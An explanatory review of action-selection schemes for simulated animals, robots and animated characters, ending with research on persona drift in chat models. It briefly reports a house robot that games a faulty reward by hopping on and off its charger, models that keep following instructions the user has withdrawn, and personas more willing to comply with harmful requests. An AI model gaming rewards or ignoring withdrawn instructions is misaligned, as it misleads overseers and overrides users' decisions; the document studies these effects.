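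Lorenz's reservoir scheme was harder to repair. The reservoir for reproduction kept filling when there were no mates, until the animal pursued mating even when it needed to escape from a predator. A single bite of food emptied the feeding reservoir, so the animal switched to something else after every mouthful. If the weather improved, the temperature reservoir stayed full, and the animal kept trying to solve a problem that no longer existed. Tyrrell put a ceiling on the reservoirs, let each bite drain only part of the feeding reservoir, and allowed events such as a change in temperature to empty reservoirs.

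The remaining fault was in the theory itself. Even a constant need keeps filling the reservoir, so two equally hungry animals can have very different urges to eat if one has been hungry for longer. Tyrrell couldn't find settings that kept the reservoir levels matched to the animal's needs throughout its life.

This scheme scored less than half as much as the drives scheme, yet its behaviour seemed to Tyrrell more single-minded and purposeful than that of any other. The score is therefore no guide to how coherent an agent looks. However, this was Tyrrell's own impression from watching the display, and nobody asked observers to rate the animals.

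The plain version of Rosenblatt and Payton's free-flow scheme scored zero in every test. Almost every need gives some support to moving in some direction, while only hunger supports eating. When the scheme added these preferences, moving nearly always had the highest total, so the animal kept walking without stopping to eat, drink or mate.

Tyrrell penalised preparatory actions, such as approaching food, for the time they would take and the chance that something would interrupt them. He also replaced the sum of preferences with a compromise between the sum and the largest preference. Suppose that an animal's hunger gives 0.5 each to approaching food it can see, approaching food it remembers and exploring, and that all three lie to the west. Adding them gives west 1.5, which counts the same hunger three times, even though the animal may not need the other two options once it reaches the visible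 food.

The comparison between the rigid hierarchy and the extended free-flow scheme comes closest to a controlled one. Tyrrell gave both the same nodes, connections and weights below the top level, including the penalties. At the top, the rigid hierarchy chose one need, as the drive scheme does, instead of combining preferences. It averaged 6.11, while the extended free-flow scheme averaged 8.31. The inputs at the top also differed, so the gap may not be due entirely to combining preferences, but this is better evidence than a comparison between two unrelated designs.

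### Why Maes's network failed

In Maes's network, hunger influences preparatory behaviours, such as approaching food, only through the eating behaviours. This indirect route caused the two faults that Tyrrell considered most serious.

One problem is how to combine activation that arrives from several behaviours. Approaching food receives activation from three eating behaviours, one each for cereal, fruit and prey. All three pass on the same hunger, so the network should divide the total by three. Exploring receives activation that began with hunger, thirst and the urge to mate. These are separate needs, so the network should add them up without dividing. But activation is a number that doesn't record which need it came from, so the network has to apply the same rule to both. Dividing gives exploring too little activation, while not dividing makes the agent approach food almost all the time.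 Tyrrell eventually averaged the two rules, a compromise with no real justification.

The second fault is a feedback loop. Suppose an animal is standing at food and is equally hungry and thirsty, with water some distance away. It should eat, since the benefit is immediate. But drinking can't run yet, so it sends activation back to approaching water, which sends activation forward to drinking, and each raises the other's activation at every cycle. Eating is ready to run, so it has no such loop with approaching food. In a simplified case where all the behaviours start at zero, Tyrrell shows that approaching water overtakes eating within five cycles, whatever the network's settings, and the animal walks away from its food.

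Sending hunger directly to both eating and approaching food would avoid the problem, but Tyrrell judged that this would be a different mechanism. Maes had reported that the network worked well on planning problems, so its score of 0.25 doesn't prove that it fails at every task. But the analysis gives reason to expect trouble in any agent with many goals and several actions available at once.

### Persistence, interruption and compromise

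Tyrrell drew up 14 requirements for a good arbitration scheme from these results. One is persistence, because an animal loses travel time when it switches to another need. For the same reason, it should tend to finish a sequence of actions it has begun.

A scheme must also let the animal interrupt what it is doing, such as eating, when a predator or a rare opportunity appears. If a receptive mate is in the same square, the animal may do better to mate now and clean its fur later, even if cleaning is worth more, because it can clean itself at almost any time. The choice of behaviour therefore has to depend on both need and whether the chance to act will still be there later.

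The requirement to compromise between needs most clearly separates the free-flow scheme from the others. The drive scheme, Lorenz's reservoirs and the rigid hierarchy all rule out every need but one before selecting an action. Maes's network doesn't, but it has no way to combine the action preferences arising from different needs.

Tyrrell was less sure that the best scheme in the comparison satisfied persistence, and marked both persistence and the completion of sequences with a question mark. The scheme had no specific protection against dithering. It promotes persistence and the completion of sequences only indirectly, because nearby food or water has a stronger influence than the same thing further away. Tyrrell suggests that adding persistence might raise the score further.

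The list is also not an independent test of the winning free-flow scheme, because Tyrrell derived the requirements from the same experiments that guided the changes to that scheme.

### Bryson's reply

Bryson used the same world to defend the kind of design Tyrrell had rejected. Bryson argued that an agent can safely ignore much of its surroundings while it pursues an important goal, and that this makes the agent much easier to build.

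The agent used an architecture called Edmund, which has a ranked list of drives at the top. Each drive leads to a plan with a few ranked steps, some of which are fixed sequences of actions. The program runs the highest-ranked step whose conditions are met. After every action, it returns to the top and checks the drives again, so a predator can interrupt a plan at any point. However, the agent follows only one branch at a time and doesn't add up the preferences of the others.

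Bryson began with a program that only pursued mates, so the animal could not dither between behaviours. On average, it lived for less than half a day but mated slightly more than twice. That was about eight times the average for Maes's network and not far below the average for the Lorenz scheme, which was designed to manage all thirteen problems.

Bryson then added fleeing, heading home, looking around and using food and water. Heading home and looking around could override lower-ranked behaviours, but after either ran, it couldn't run again for at least five cycles. This gave the lower-ranked behaviours a turn, which a fixed ranking alone doesn't guarantee.

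At this stage, the animal scored about 65% as much as the extended free-flow scheme. Bryson watched it on the display and found that it froze when it saw cat-like predators, which then killed it. It also hid too much, and when Bryson reduced that tendency, it wandered too far and couldn't find its den.

Bryson's agent also ran into cliffs and other animals while chasing mates. Bryson changed the routine that picks a direction towards a mate so that it took these dangers into account. This is very close to the compromise that the free-flow scheme was designed to find, but it happens inside one behaviour instead of in the arbiter. The hierarchy therefore still relied on some compromise, and some of its success may come from Bryson's choice of where to build it in.

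The animal also saw predators that weren't there. If it responded to all of them, its behaviour became too disjointed for it to mate, and if it ignored too many, it died young. Bryson tried random values for six thresholds over 4,400 trials and tested the most successful sets further. The best set raised the average score by 25%.

After some final changes aimed at the altered-movement version, Bryson compared the two schemes over 6,600 lives. Bryson also ran both in worlds with much less food. Fruit sources, for example, fell from 50–81 at the start to 5–35.

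| Version | Edmund | Free flow | Edmund, scarce food | Free flow, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Altered navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With the original amount of food, Edmund did significantly better in three versions and significantly worse in the fourth. Its average was about 8.5 against 8.3, which Bryson found was not a significant difference overall. When food was scarce, Edmund did significantly better overall, although it still did worse in the altered-movement version.

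The results with scarce food are a good reason not to treat Tyrrell's ranking as general. In the standard version, scarcity lowered the free-flow scheme's score by about 40% and Edmund's by about 10%. Tyrrell had set the free-flow scheme's 75 weights in a world with plenty of food. That might explain its larger drop, but Bryson didn't retune the weights to find out.

Edmund was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds against 264 weights. Bryson estimates that its control system was about a tenth as complex and reports that programming it took roughly six days. But Bryson acknowledges that having an earlier result to beat was an advantage, and could also search for good thresholds in a way that Tyrrell had found impractical for larger schemes. The experiment shows that a carefully built hierarchy can match a free-flow scheme, but not that hierarchy was the reason, since Tyrrell's own rigid hierarchy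 averaged only 6.11 in the same world.

### Behaviours that learn what they would lose

Tyrrell and Bryson both had to decide how strongly each behaviour should compete. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, let the behaviours learn this from experience.

The setting is an imaginary house robot on a grid. It has to pick up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its charger. Each behaviour learns the value of every action for its own goal, meaning the reward it can expect now and later, with later rewards counting for less. In Humphrys's W-learning, each behaviour also learns a weight W for each situation. The behaviour with the largest weight controls the next action, and all the others then update their weights:

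W ← (1 − α)W + α(P − A)

P is the reward the behaviour expected if it had been in control. A is the reward it received, plus what it can still expect from the robot's new situation. The learning rate α sets how much each experience changes the weight. If α is 0.1 and a behaviour loses 0.9 in reward each time another is in control, its weight rises from 0 to 0.09, then to 0.171, and gradually approaches 0.9. The weight therefore comes to measure this loss.

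Humphrys gives an example with two behaviours. The first has an expected reward of 1.1 from one action and 1 from another. The second has an expected reward of 0 from the first action and 0.9 from the other. If the behaviour with the highest expected reward wins, the robot takes the first action, for a total of 1.1. Under W-learning, the behaviour with the most to lose wins. The first would lose only 0.1 and the second would lose 0.9, so the second wins and the total is 1.9. The robot makes a small detour that sets one goal back slightly and helps the other a great deal, although neither behaviour is programmed to cooperate.

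In the house, the best W-learning robot scored 13.446 points per 100 steps. Humphrys's hand-written program, which always put fires before people and people before dirt, scored 8.612. A single learner that tried to handle everything at once scored 6.285. The comparison was not quite fair, because a genetic algorithm had searched for the best reward sizes for the W-learning behaviours, using populations of up to 60 over about 30 generations.

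Two other methods, however, scored higher than W-learning. A system in which a central component learned which behaviour to put in control scored 13.641, though it needed far more memory. Simply choosing the behaviour with the highest expected reward scored 15.313. Humphrys suggests that the house seldom produces conflicts like the one in the example. Almost everything the robot does is a movement towards or away from something, so if two directions are almost equally good for one behaviour, they are usually about equally good for the other. W-learning's advantage would have to show up in a world with sharper conflicts.

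Humphrys's *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* looks more closely at what the winning behaviours did. The behaviour that identified people mostly dropped out of the competition, because the one that followed strangers also approached anyone unidentified, which met the first behaviour's goal. A behaviour that rarely takes control isn't necessarily neglected, so a designer has to check whether its goal is being met.

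Humphrys also argues that W-learning avoids dithering, because interrupting a behaviour that is about to receive a reward loses more than interrupting one that has just started working towards it. This is plausible, and resembles the way nearby food keeps Tyrrell's animal in place. But his evidence is the robot's score and learned weights, and he doesn't count how often it switched between behaviours.

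An earlier version of the house robot did switch constantly, because of a fault in its scoring. Humphrys had awarded a full point each time it arrived at its charger, and the genetic algorithm found a robot that jumped on and off the charger without stopping, collecting 29.590 points per 100 steps. The arbiter was working very well, though anyone watching would probably have called this dithering. Humphrys removed the fault by cutting the reward for arriving to 0.1. A bias towards continuing would have hidden the problem without correcting what the robot was rewarded for.

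### Selection circuits on robots

In each of these simulations, a program works out what the agent perceives and what its movements achieve. Tyrrell accepted that robots have an advantage here, because a roboticist can't easily overlook faulty sensors or failed movements. But the robots of the time could recognise few objects and do little except move around, so they couldn't be used to test a scheme on thirteen competing problems.

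The schemes so far came mostly from engineers and theories of animal behaviour. Another approach is to copy the circuits animals use. In *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, Prescott (2007) asks whether nervous systems contain parts that specialise in selection, or whether selection emerges from the interaction of parts with other jobs.

Jellyfish seem to arbitrate between behaviours largely without a specialised arbiter. In *Aurelia aurita*, one nerve network controls swimming and another coordinates feeding. The two networks meet in eight clusters around the edge of the body, which help to produce the swimming rhythm. Activity in the feeding network can stop that rhythm or speed it up at these clusters.

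Vertebrates have structures that are more central, including the basal ganglia and the brainstem's medial reticular formation. Prescott proposes that growing brains may have needed them to limit the number of connections. Twenty behaviours that all inhibit one another directly need 380 connections, but only 40 if each sends one signal to a central selector and receives one back. A separate selector may also let a designer add or remove behaviours with less risk of disrupting the rest.

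In the robot tests of basal-ganglia models described earlier, such a selector controlled movements that take time and can interfere with one another. But those tests are scored by how cleanly one behaviour wins out over the others, while Tyrrell's world is scored by number of offspring, so the results can't be compared on a single scale.

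## Case studies of robots and animated characters

Tyrrell and Bryson could score their simulated animals by counting how often they mated. Robots and animated characters also have to make sense to the people watching them. Their builders published few measurements but described what happened when they ran separate behaviours together in one body.

### Attila's hormones

Brooks designed the six-legged robot Attila to explore a planet for days without instructions. It was meant to recharge from solar power, shut down at night, climb over rough ground, recover from falls and choose interesting views to send back by radio. But when Brooks described the robot, his group had written only the behaviours for basic survival and walking. These put the robot to sleep when its battery ran low, turned it the right way up, made it stand, kept its body parallel to the ground and moved its legs.

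To coordinate these behaviours, which shared motors, Brooks gave Attila a global state modelled on hormones, following Edward Kravitz's account of how hormones affect lobsters. Any process in the robot can excite a condition, such as drowsiness or panic, and contributions from several processes add up. Each condition has a level from 0 to 15, which by default falls at a constant rate, taking 180 seconds to go from 15 to 0. The conditions determine the values of what Brooks calls releasers, which have names such as adrenaline and sleepine. Releasers raise or lower the activation of individual behaviours. A behaviour becomes active when its activation passes a threshold, and some built-in persistence keeps it from switching off immediately.

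A condition makes some behaviours more likely to respond to what the robot senses next, without commanding any particular action. For example, Attila is much more likely to become "fearful" at a touch on its whisker if it has just been walking over rough ground. Suppose a behaviour activates when panic reaches 8, rough ground has raised panic to 6, and a touch adds 5. A touch within the next 36 seconds activates the behaviour. After a minute, panic has fallen to 1, so the same touch raises it only to 6 and the behaviour stays inactive.

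The slow decay keeps the robot from reacting to every brief change in its sensors, which should reduce dithering. But it also makes the robot harder to understand, because someone who didn't see the rough ground can't tell why one touch caused a reaction and another didn't. A builder can also make a condition sustain itself, so that above a certain level it rises to its maximum and stays there. This could leave the robot panicking long after the danger has passed.

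Brooks writes that the hormone system leads to coherent behaviour, but doesn't compare the robot's behaviour with and without it. He expected the number of conditions to stay fairly small, because their interactions would otherwise become unwieldy. Behaviours that never interfere with each other don't need the hormones, and he thought higher-level behaviours might need other kinds of arbitration. Attila uses a global state to coordinate a few simple behaviours, but its builder doubted that the same method would be enough for the full mission.

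### What went wrong with the Woggles

In 1992, a group of 13 researchers built the Woggles, small emotional characters that interacted with one another and with the user in a virtual world. The group included members of the Oz Project at Carnegie Mellon University, which worked on believable characters. Phoebe Sengers, one of the builders, wrote a doctoral thesis, *Anti-Boxology* (1998), that describes what went wrong.

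The group first wrote behaviours such as sleeping, dancing, moping, fighting and playing follow-the-leader. Each was fairly easy to write and a pleasure to watch, but problems appeared when the group combined them. A Woggle might try to fight and sleep at the same time, which the builders called "emergent nightmares". A Woggle startled awake might do several other things with its eyes still shut. Some Woggles switched behaviours so quickly that nobody could tell what they were doing, or alternated between two behaviours until something in their surroundings changed drastically. At other times, a Woggle kept doing something when it clearly should have stopped.

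The Woggles therefore showed four of the failures that the arbitration rules predict: interference, carry-over, dithering and uninterruptible behaviour.

With a deadline approaching, the builders allowed each Woggle only one high-level behaviour at a time. They also reset the most important parts of its body at every switch, so that it opened its eyes, stopped trembling and stood up straight. This helped, but the faults kept coming back. Resetting the body can also look odd. Silas, an animated dog built by Bruce Blumberg, always stood up between actions so that its movements would join smoothly, even when it was going from lying down to sitting.

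Bryan Loyall, who co-designed Hap, the software that ran the Woggles, believed that a bug in how Hap handled conflicting goals caused many of the faults. Sengers accepts that this may be part of the explanation, but reports that designers who used a corrected version still had substantial problems. Because the bug may have caused some of them, the list of faults is weaker evidence against building agents from separate behaviours.

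### Two kinds of underintegration

In Sengers's explanation, these agents constantly reconsider which behaviour is best and switch as soon as another ranks higher. As a result, they change abruptly between shallow behaviours and spend little time in each. A programmer can adjust a few behaviours by hand until they work together, but each new behaviour adds interactions to manage, and the agent's overall activity gradually loses coherence. According to Sengers, Brooks considered integrating more than a dozen behaviours an open challenge.

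In a later essay, *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents* (2004), Sengers calls this fault "schizophrenia", but acknowledges that the word is loaded. She also uses a plainer term, "underintegration", meaning that the parts of an agent don't take account of one another, so the whole looks disjointed.

Underintegration can occur between functions or between behaviours. If an agent has separate modules for functions such as speech and vision, one module may lack information that another has. The agent may say a word it can't understand when it hears it, or look at an object that has no effect on what it does next. Behaviour-based designs avoid much of this by giving each behaviour all the functions it needs, but then the behaviours fail to fit together. Sengers's earlier essay *Fabricated Subjects* (1996) describes an agent that knows how to do things but not when to do them, so it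 sleeps when it should be fighting.

Underintegration between behaviours looks different in different designs. Silas chose between whole behaviours. Because each was well made and easy to recognise, the jumps between them were more obvious. Improving individual behaviours can therefore make an agent look less coherent. Pengi, Philip Agre and David Chapman's program for playing a video game, chose single actions, so it mixed actions from different activities. They found some of these mixtures useful in ways they hadn't anticipated and others silly. Sengers expected a character controlled by Maes's network to switch rapidly and get stuck in loops, but said this was hard to judge without seeing one in action.

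Whether abrupt changes in behaviour matter depends on what the agent is for. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch abruptly from cleaning to wandering without cleaning any worse. But someone operating a partly autonomous robot from a distance needs to see quickly what it is doing, and rapid or abrupt changes make that harder. In a film or game, such changes also remind viewers that the character is a machine.

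### Why viewers notice the joins

To build an artificial dog, a designer watches real dogs, picks out activities such as eating, sleeping and playing fetch, and builds a module for each. Viewers divide up a dog's activity in much the same way, so they can easily see where one module ends and another begins. Everything the artificial dog does belongs to one of these modules, whereas a real dog also does many things that don't fit any of the labels, and there is no sharp boundary between its being awake and being asleep.

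Sengers concludes that dividing an agent into separate behaviours inevitably causes underintegration. Loyall had proposed designing all the parts together, but the experience with the Woggles convinced Sengers that this was impractical for large agents. Without separate modules, programmers can't understand or debug the code.

Sengers's argument gives a good reason why viewers should notice the joins, but "inevitable" is a strong word for her evidence. She drew on a small number of agents that she had programmed, watched or read about in their builders' reports. Her argument also assumes that someone is judging the agent alone. When she considered the designer and the audience as well, she saw that designers could keep the modules by putting the joins where viewers wouldn't expect them.

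Sengers gives the example of a guard dog barking at a burglar. When its tiredness passes the threshold for sleep, it immediately collapses on the floor, and a viewer may wonder whether the burglar has drugged it. Sengers would add a transition, an extra behaviour that takes over when the dog is about to switch from barking to sleeping. The dog would start to droop, bark more slowly, lie down, bark a few more times, yawn and fall asleep. The software now switches behaviour twice instead of once, but the first switch comes while the dog is still barking and the second when it is already falling asleep, so neither is easy to see.

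The transition only lets the viewer see why the dog sleeps. It doesn't make sleeping a better decision, because the dog still leaves the house to the burglar. In Brooks's terms, the dog has become more coherent but no more salient or adequate.

### Signs, transitions and metalevel controls

Animators could already smooth one movement into another, for example by having a program average two poses or simulate how a body would move between them. These methods don't work on whole activities because, as Sengers points out, there is no sensible average of going to the store and staying at home. To connect activities, she built the Expressivator, an extension of Hap.

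The Expressivator organises an agent around what viewers should understand. Its smallest unit is a sign, a set of movements that viewers are likely to interpret in a particular way. The same movement can be a different sign in a different context. For example, a lamp character's jump means "taking a step" when the lamp is walking, but "hopping around" when it is banging its head on the ground. Signs combine into low-level signifiers, which are behaviours that the designer intends viewers to recognise, such as looking around or trembling. These combine into high-level signifiers, such as exercising.

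This means the designer has to write behaviour that viewers can see. A Woggle could watch out for insults from other Woggles by checking whether one of them was approaching, but viewers would not see the check. To turn it into a signifier, the designer would make the Woggle glance around now and then and become nervous when a frequent insulter came near.

The agent also keeps a record of what viewers have probably understood so far. Viewers need to see the lamp hit its head a few times before they realise what it is doing, so recording which behaviour is running is not enough. The agent therefore stores each sign after the lamp has displayed it. When the right signs are in memory, the agent records that the lamp has communicated a low-level signifier, and then does the same for high-level signifiers. Other behaviours can consult this record. If viewers have just seen the lamp hiding from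 a guard, the lamp can look nervously at the guard as it starts to walk. But the agent never observes the viewers, so if the designer has misjudged how people will interpret a movement, the record is wrong and the agent cannot detect the error.

Transitions show why the agent is changing its behaviour. Each one has two parts. The first runs in the background and decides when to switch, which behaviour to end, which to start and why. The second finds a suitable way to show that reason, given what is happening and what viewers already know.

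A transition must end one behaviour and start another, which ordinary behaviours in these systems can't do. Sengers therefore added metalevel controls, which let behaviours affect one another directly. A behaviour can check which others are running or have run recently, start or delete them, and change the variables that affect how they run. It can also add sub-behaviours to another behaviour, move running sub-behaviours between behaviours, or stop a behaviour from sending commands to the body.

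Blumberg had already given Silas, his animated dog, a limited way for a behaviour that wasn't in control to influence the one that was. A behaviour could issue a primary command, which told the body to do something, or a secondary command, which took effect unless a more important behaviour blocked it. It could also issue a meta-level command, which affected how the dog did something without deciding whether it did it. For example, a behaviour could make the dog walk slowly whenever it walked. The dog's manner could therefore stay the same when its activity changed.

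Sengers accepts that metalevel controls depart from the principle that behaviours should be separate and interact as little as possible, but considers the controls worthwhile. In her experience, they saved hours of adjusting behaviours that conflicted over control of the body, because the programmer could have one behaviour delete another that no longer suited the situation.

### The Patient, the schedule and the Overseer

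Sengers tested the Expressivator in *The Industrial Graveyard*, a virtual junkyard where a discarded lamp called the Patient lives. Another character, the Overseer, punishes the Patient whenever it becomes too active. In one scene, the Patient finds a schedule of daily activities on the fence and goes over to read it. The Overseer comes up behind the Patient, changes the time to 10:00 and makes it exercise, the activity scheduled for that hour.

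Without transitions, the Patient stops reading and starts exercising the instant it senses the Overseer. Sengers notes that this response is correct and couldn't be faster. But viewers see a lamp suddenly stop reading and start jumping about, and they have to guess what the change has to do with the Overseer, the clock and the schedule.

With transitions, the Patient glances at the Overseer and goes back to reading. Viewers have already seen how frightened it usually is, so they can infer that it hasn't yet realised who is behind it. Then it gives a start, looks back again, and checks the clock and the schedule. It whirls round to face the Overseer and exercises frantically, slowing down as the Overseer leaves. Although carry-over was a fault when a Woggle kept its eyes shut after waking, here the fear that carries over from the transition into the exercise helps viewers connect one activity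 with the next.

The Patient makes the same decision in both versions, so any difference in how coherent it seems must come from how it shows that decision. The reason it shows viewers doesn't have to match what happens in the program. When a character in this world "reads" the schedule, it moves its head across the lines but takes nothing in, because Sengers programmed the lines' positions and contents in advance. Viewers who think the lamp read the schedule to find out what to do have understood the story, but not how the software works.

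### How many transitions an agent needs

Writing a separate transition from every behaviour to every other would soon become unmanageable. The Patient's eight high-level signifiers allowed 56 possible switches (8 × 7, counting each direction separately), but Sengers wrote only 15 transitions for them. Its 16 low-level signifiers could have required 240 transitions, but 25 were enough.

Sengers needed so few transitions for several reasons. Low-level signifiers need transitions between them only if they belong to the same high-level signifier, because a transition at the higher level covers the other cases. Some transitions were generic and could lead from any behaviour to a particular one. Many of the remaining switches between behaviours made no sense for this character, so she never had to write transitions for them.

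It is hard to tell from one character how quickly the work would grow. An agent with 20 high-level signifiers has 380 possible switches. It would need about 38 transitions if their number rises in proportion to the number of signifiers, or about 102 if it rises in proportion to the number of possible switches. The Patient also had fewer high-level activities than the dozen that Brooks named as the hard case, so it doesn't show that transitions solve the problem of combining many behaviours.

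### A designer's own assessment

Nobody tested whether viewers understood the Patient better with transitions. Sengers planned a user study, but she writes in her thesis that it "never came into being". The evidence is her own analysis of scenes she had designed. She writes that the Expressivator provides a basis for better understanding, but that this doesn't necessarily mean people understood more.

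Sengers's judgement of the Patient should be treated with caution because she designed it and knew what every movement was supposed to mean. The builders of the Woggles had thought their characters' behaviour was clear. To people who knew the code, a small, flat Woggle was obviously moping, but other people had trouble recognising the behaviours and emotions the builders had in mind.

The animation was another weakness. Sengers acknowledges that viewers sometimes had trouble interpreting the lamp's simple movements, and that the method fails if a sigh looks like a cough. The part of the program that chose actions also couldn't control their timing precisely, because a separate part carried them out. Sengers could have run a simple experiment, showing the schedule scene to some viewers with transitions and to others without them, then asking both groups why the lamp had started to exercise.

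### Coherence as communication

Based on this work, Sengers proposes treating an agent as a message from its designer to an audience, whereas most researchers treated it as an independent creature that had to choose the right action. Under her proposal, the agent's behaviours also have to make clear what it is doing and why. On this view, coherence depends partly on communication, and a designer can improve it without changing any of the agent's decisions.

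This fits Brooks's definition of coherence and Tyrrell's impression that a low-scoring scheme looked the most purposeful. But better communication can't fix every kind of incoherence. If the hungry and thirsty agent described earlier spent one step at each end of its walk showing why it was leaving, each need would grow by 9 on every round trip instead of 7. These transitions would explain the agent's switches to viewers, but it would die sooner, so it would still need persistence.

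One of two published responses to Sengers's essay, *Michael Mateas responds* (2004), agrees with the move from autonomy to readability. Mateas, who combines AI research with art, adds that a system has to work for both its author and its audience. The Expressivator gives an author a usable way to write an agent, and the audience then has to be able to read the result. He questions why Sengers limits her approach to agents, and gives the example of *Terminal Time*, a system he helped create that generates ideologically biased historical documentaries in response to an audience. It isn't an agent in any useful sense, but its creators also have to consider how people will interpret it. *Phoebe Sengers responds in turn* (2004) accepts that her principles apply to AI systems generally, and adds that if they are extended to all computer systems, they become what researchers in human-computer interaction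 had known all along.

Lucy Suchman, whose account of human action had influenced the design of Pengi, was more critical. In *Lucy Suchman responds (excerpt)* (2004), she finds the essay itself poorly integrated because it puts a critique of psychiatry beside a description of software. She also argues that designing a story for people to understand is different from people working out an understanding together. In ordinary life, she says, nobody can definitively track what they have communicated, and "Life is only metaphorically a story." This is a serious objection to the Expressivator's record of what viewers have understood, because the record contains only the designer's expectations and viewers have no way to correct it.

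Sengers largely concedes the point. She had chosen all the behaviours and transitions in advance and designed the system to convey them to viewers, which left little room for interpretation. She contrasts the Patient with *Petit Mal*, a robot by the artist Simon Penny that does little more than move around and avoid obstacles. People read much more complex behaviour into it, and Sengers thought this gave it a liveliness that the Patient lacked. But she doubted that Penny could add more complex behaviours without limiting how people could interpret the robot, and suggested that designers try something between the two.

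## Experiments on persona changes in conversation

When a Woggle behaved oddly, its builders could look in the code to see which behaviour was in control. People who test chat models usually have only the conversation, and they can rarely tell from it what caused a change in persona.

The pattern of changes can still rule out some explanations. A dithering agent goes back and forth. If a model moves steadily in one direction, or changes early and then stays put, it has some other fault.

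### One requested switch

The simplest experiment is to ask a model to adopt one persona and then its opposite. In *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images and text. They gave it a description of a personality trait, such as high openness, and held one round of conversation. They then added a description of the opposite trait to the same conversation and tested the model.

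One of their tests was the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire of 44 statements that psychologists use to measure five personality traits. The model rated its agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged the ratings for each trait.

| Requested personality | No personality | This one from the start | This one after its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
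| Low openness | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| High extraversion | 3.38 | 5.00 | 3.88 |
| Low extraversion | 3.38 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| High conscientiousness | 3.33 | 4.56 | 4.89 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3.33 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| High neuroticism | 2.88 | 4.50 | 4.38 |
| Low neuroticism | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model mostly adopted the second description, but often in a weaker form. With a low-openness description, it scored 2.3 on openness after a switch and 1.0 when it had the description from the start. With a high-openness description from the start, it scored 4.6, so the switch moved it about 64% of the way from one extreme to the other. But low extraversion and low neuroticism were as strong after a switch as from the start, and high conscientiousness was slightly stronger.

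Jia and colleagues attribute the weaker scores to carry-over from the first personality. But a description that arrives partway through a conversation may influence the model less, whatever came before it. Either effect would raise the score for low openness, because the model's ordinary score of 4.0 is also well above 1.0. A conversation with a neutral first round would distinguish between them.

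Another of the study's results fits the second explanation better. On HallusionBench, which tests whether a model reasons correctly about images, the model scored 40.6 with no personality, 23.9 with low extraversion and 14.1 with high extraversion. After a switch from low to high, it scored 29.9. A blend of the two personalities should have scored between 14.1 and 23.9, but the model moved back towards its score with no personality.

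The questionnaire also relies on the model's reports about itself. A model could agree with whichever statements match the description it was just given, without writing any differently in other conversations. The results also depend on which questionnaire is used. On a second one, with 120 statements, low extraversion did weaken after a switch, from 1.13 to 1.50. All of these results come from a single model, because the descriptions failed to produce the intended personalities in the other model the researchers tried.

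### Traces of earlier text

*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) measures how one model's writing style carries over to another that continues its conversation. One model writes the first four replies, and a substitute then takes over with those replies in its history. The substitute's style shifts towards that of the model it replaced. Most of the shift fades within one or two turns, but some remains up to turn 12.

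The researchers also had the substitute restate the earlier replies in its own style and put these versions into the history. This removed most of the lasting shift in the models they ran locally, so the old wording seems to cause much of the carry-over. Attila's panic faded within minutes, but a conversation keeps its old text, and the model processes that text again for every reply.

A model can also keep following an instruction, such as a rule for writing code, after the user has withdrawn it. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) calls this revocation inertia. *StateWise* (2026) cites an experiment in which the rate of revocation inertia in a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.01 to 0.40 as the number of constraints grew. In its own experiments with a Llama model, training on examples of following constraints doubled the rate at which the model went back to obeying withdrawn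 ones. Too large a persistence bonus causes much the same problem.

Changing the task can lower a language model's performance even when its persona stays the same. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested 15 task switches and found that many significantly reduced performance on the new task.

### Fading towards the default

Persona drift is a change in a chatbot's persona that nobody asked for. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment on it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. One copy might have to reply in French, while the other had to be joyful. To test the first copy at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a question, such as what to do in London as a tourist.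 A program then estimated how likely it was that the answer was in French.

Scores averaged over 200 conversations showed that LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its own instruction within eight rounds and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 drifted as well. Both models are old, but the experiment raised a question that applies to newer ones: when a persona fades, does the model adopt the other speaker's manner or return to its own default?

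In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found that models moved from their assigned personas towards their default one. They gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user's messages came from a fixed list rather than from a second chatbot with its own persona. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for things like recipes and travel plans.

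Another model rated the replies for the character's knowledge and style, and for whether they stayed in character. All three ratings fell over the conversation, and they fell further when the user asked for practical help. As the ratings fell, the characters' answers became more like those of the same models run without a persona. At first, the characters were more likely than the default Assistant to comply with harmful requests, but this difference shrank too.

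This change goes in one direction, so it isn't dithering. It looks more like a neglected goal, because practical requests seem to displace the instruction to stay in character. But competition from practical tasks can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the character should return as soon as someone asks about it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked about the character after conversations of different lengths, and the answers were still worse after longer ones. The decline was also about the same after interviews as after practical tasks.

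Lu and colleagues have also tracked this kind of drift in models' activations. A persona can disappear suddenly, too. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), for example, an agent that was supposed to be called Paul began to treat Paul as someone else.

### Long coding sessions

Coding agents, which read files, run programs and edit code, can work with one user for hundreds of turns. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such sessions change the default Assistant. The main comparison covered 23 models from ten organisations and used a real session with 1,242 user turns.

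They copied the session at 12 points and asked each copy a question unrelated to the work, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded each copy, so the questions couldn't affect the session itself. In a fresh chat, a model might say it has no preferences. After part of the session, it might name Python and explain why.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (completely drifted) to 3 (fully typical of the Assistant). Ding and colleagues compared these scores with those the same model received after meaningless filler of the same length. Any difference is therefore due to the session's content, not its length.

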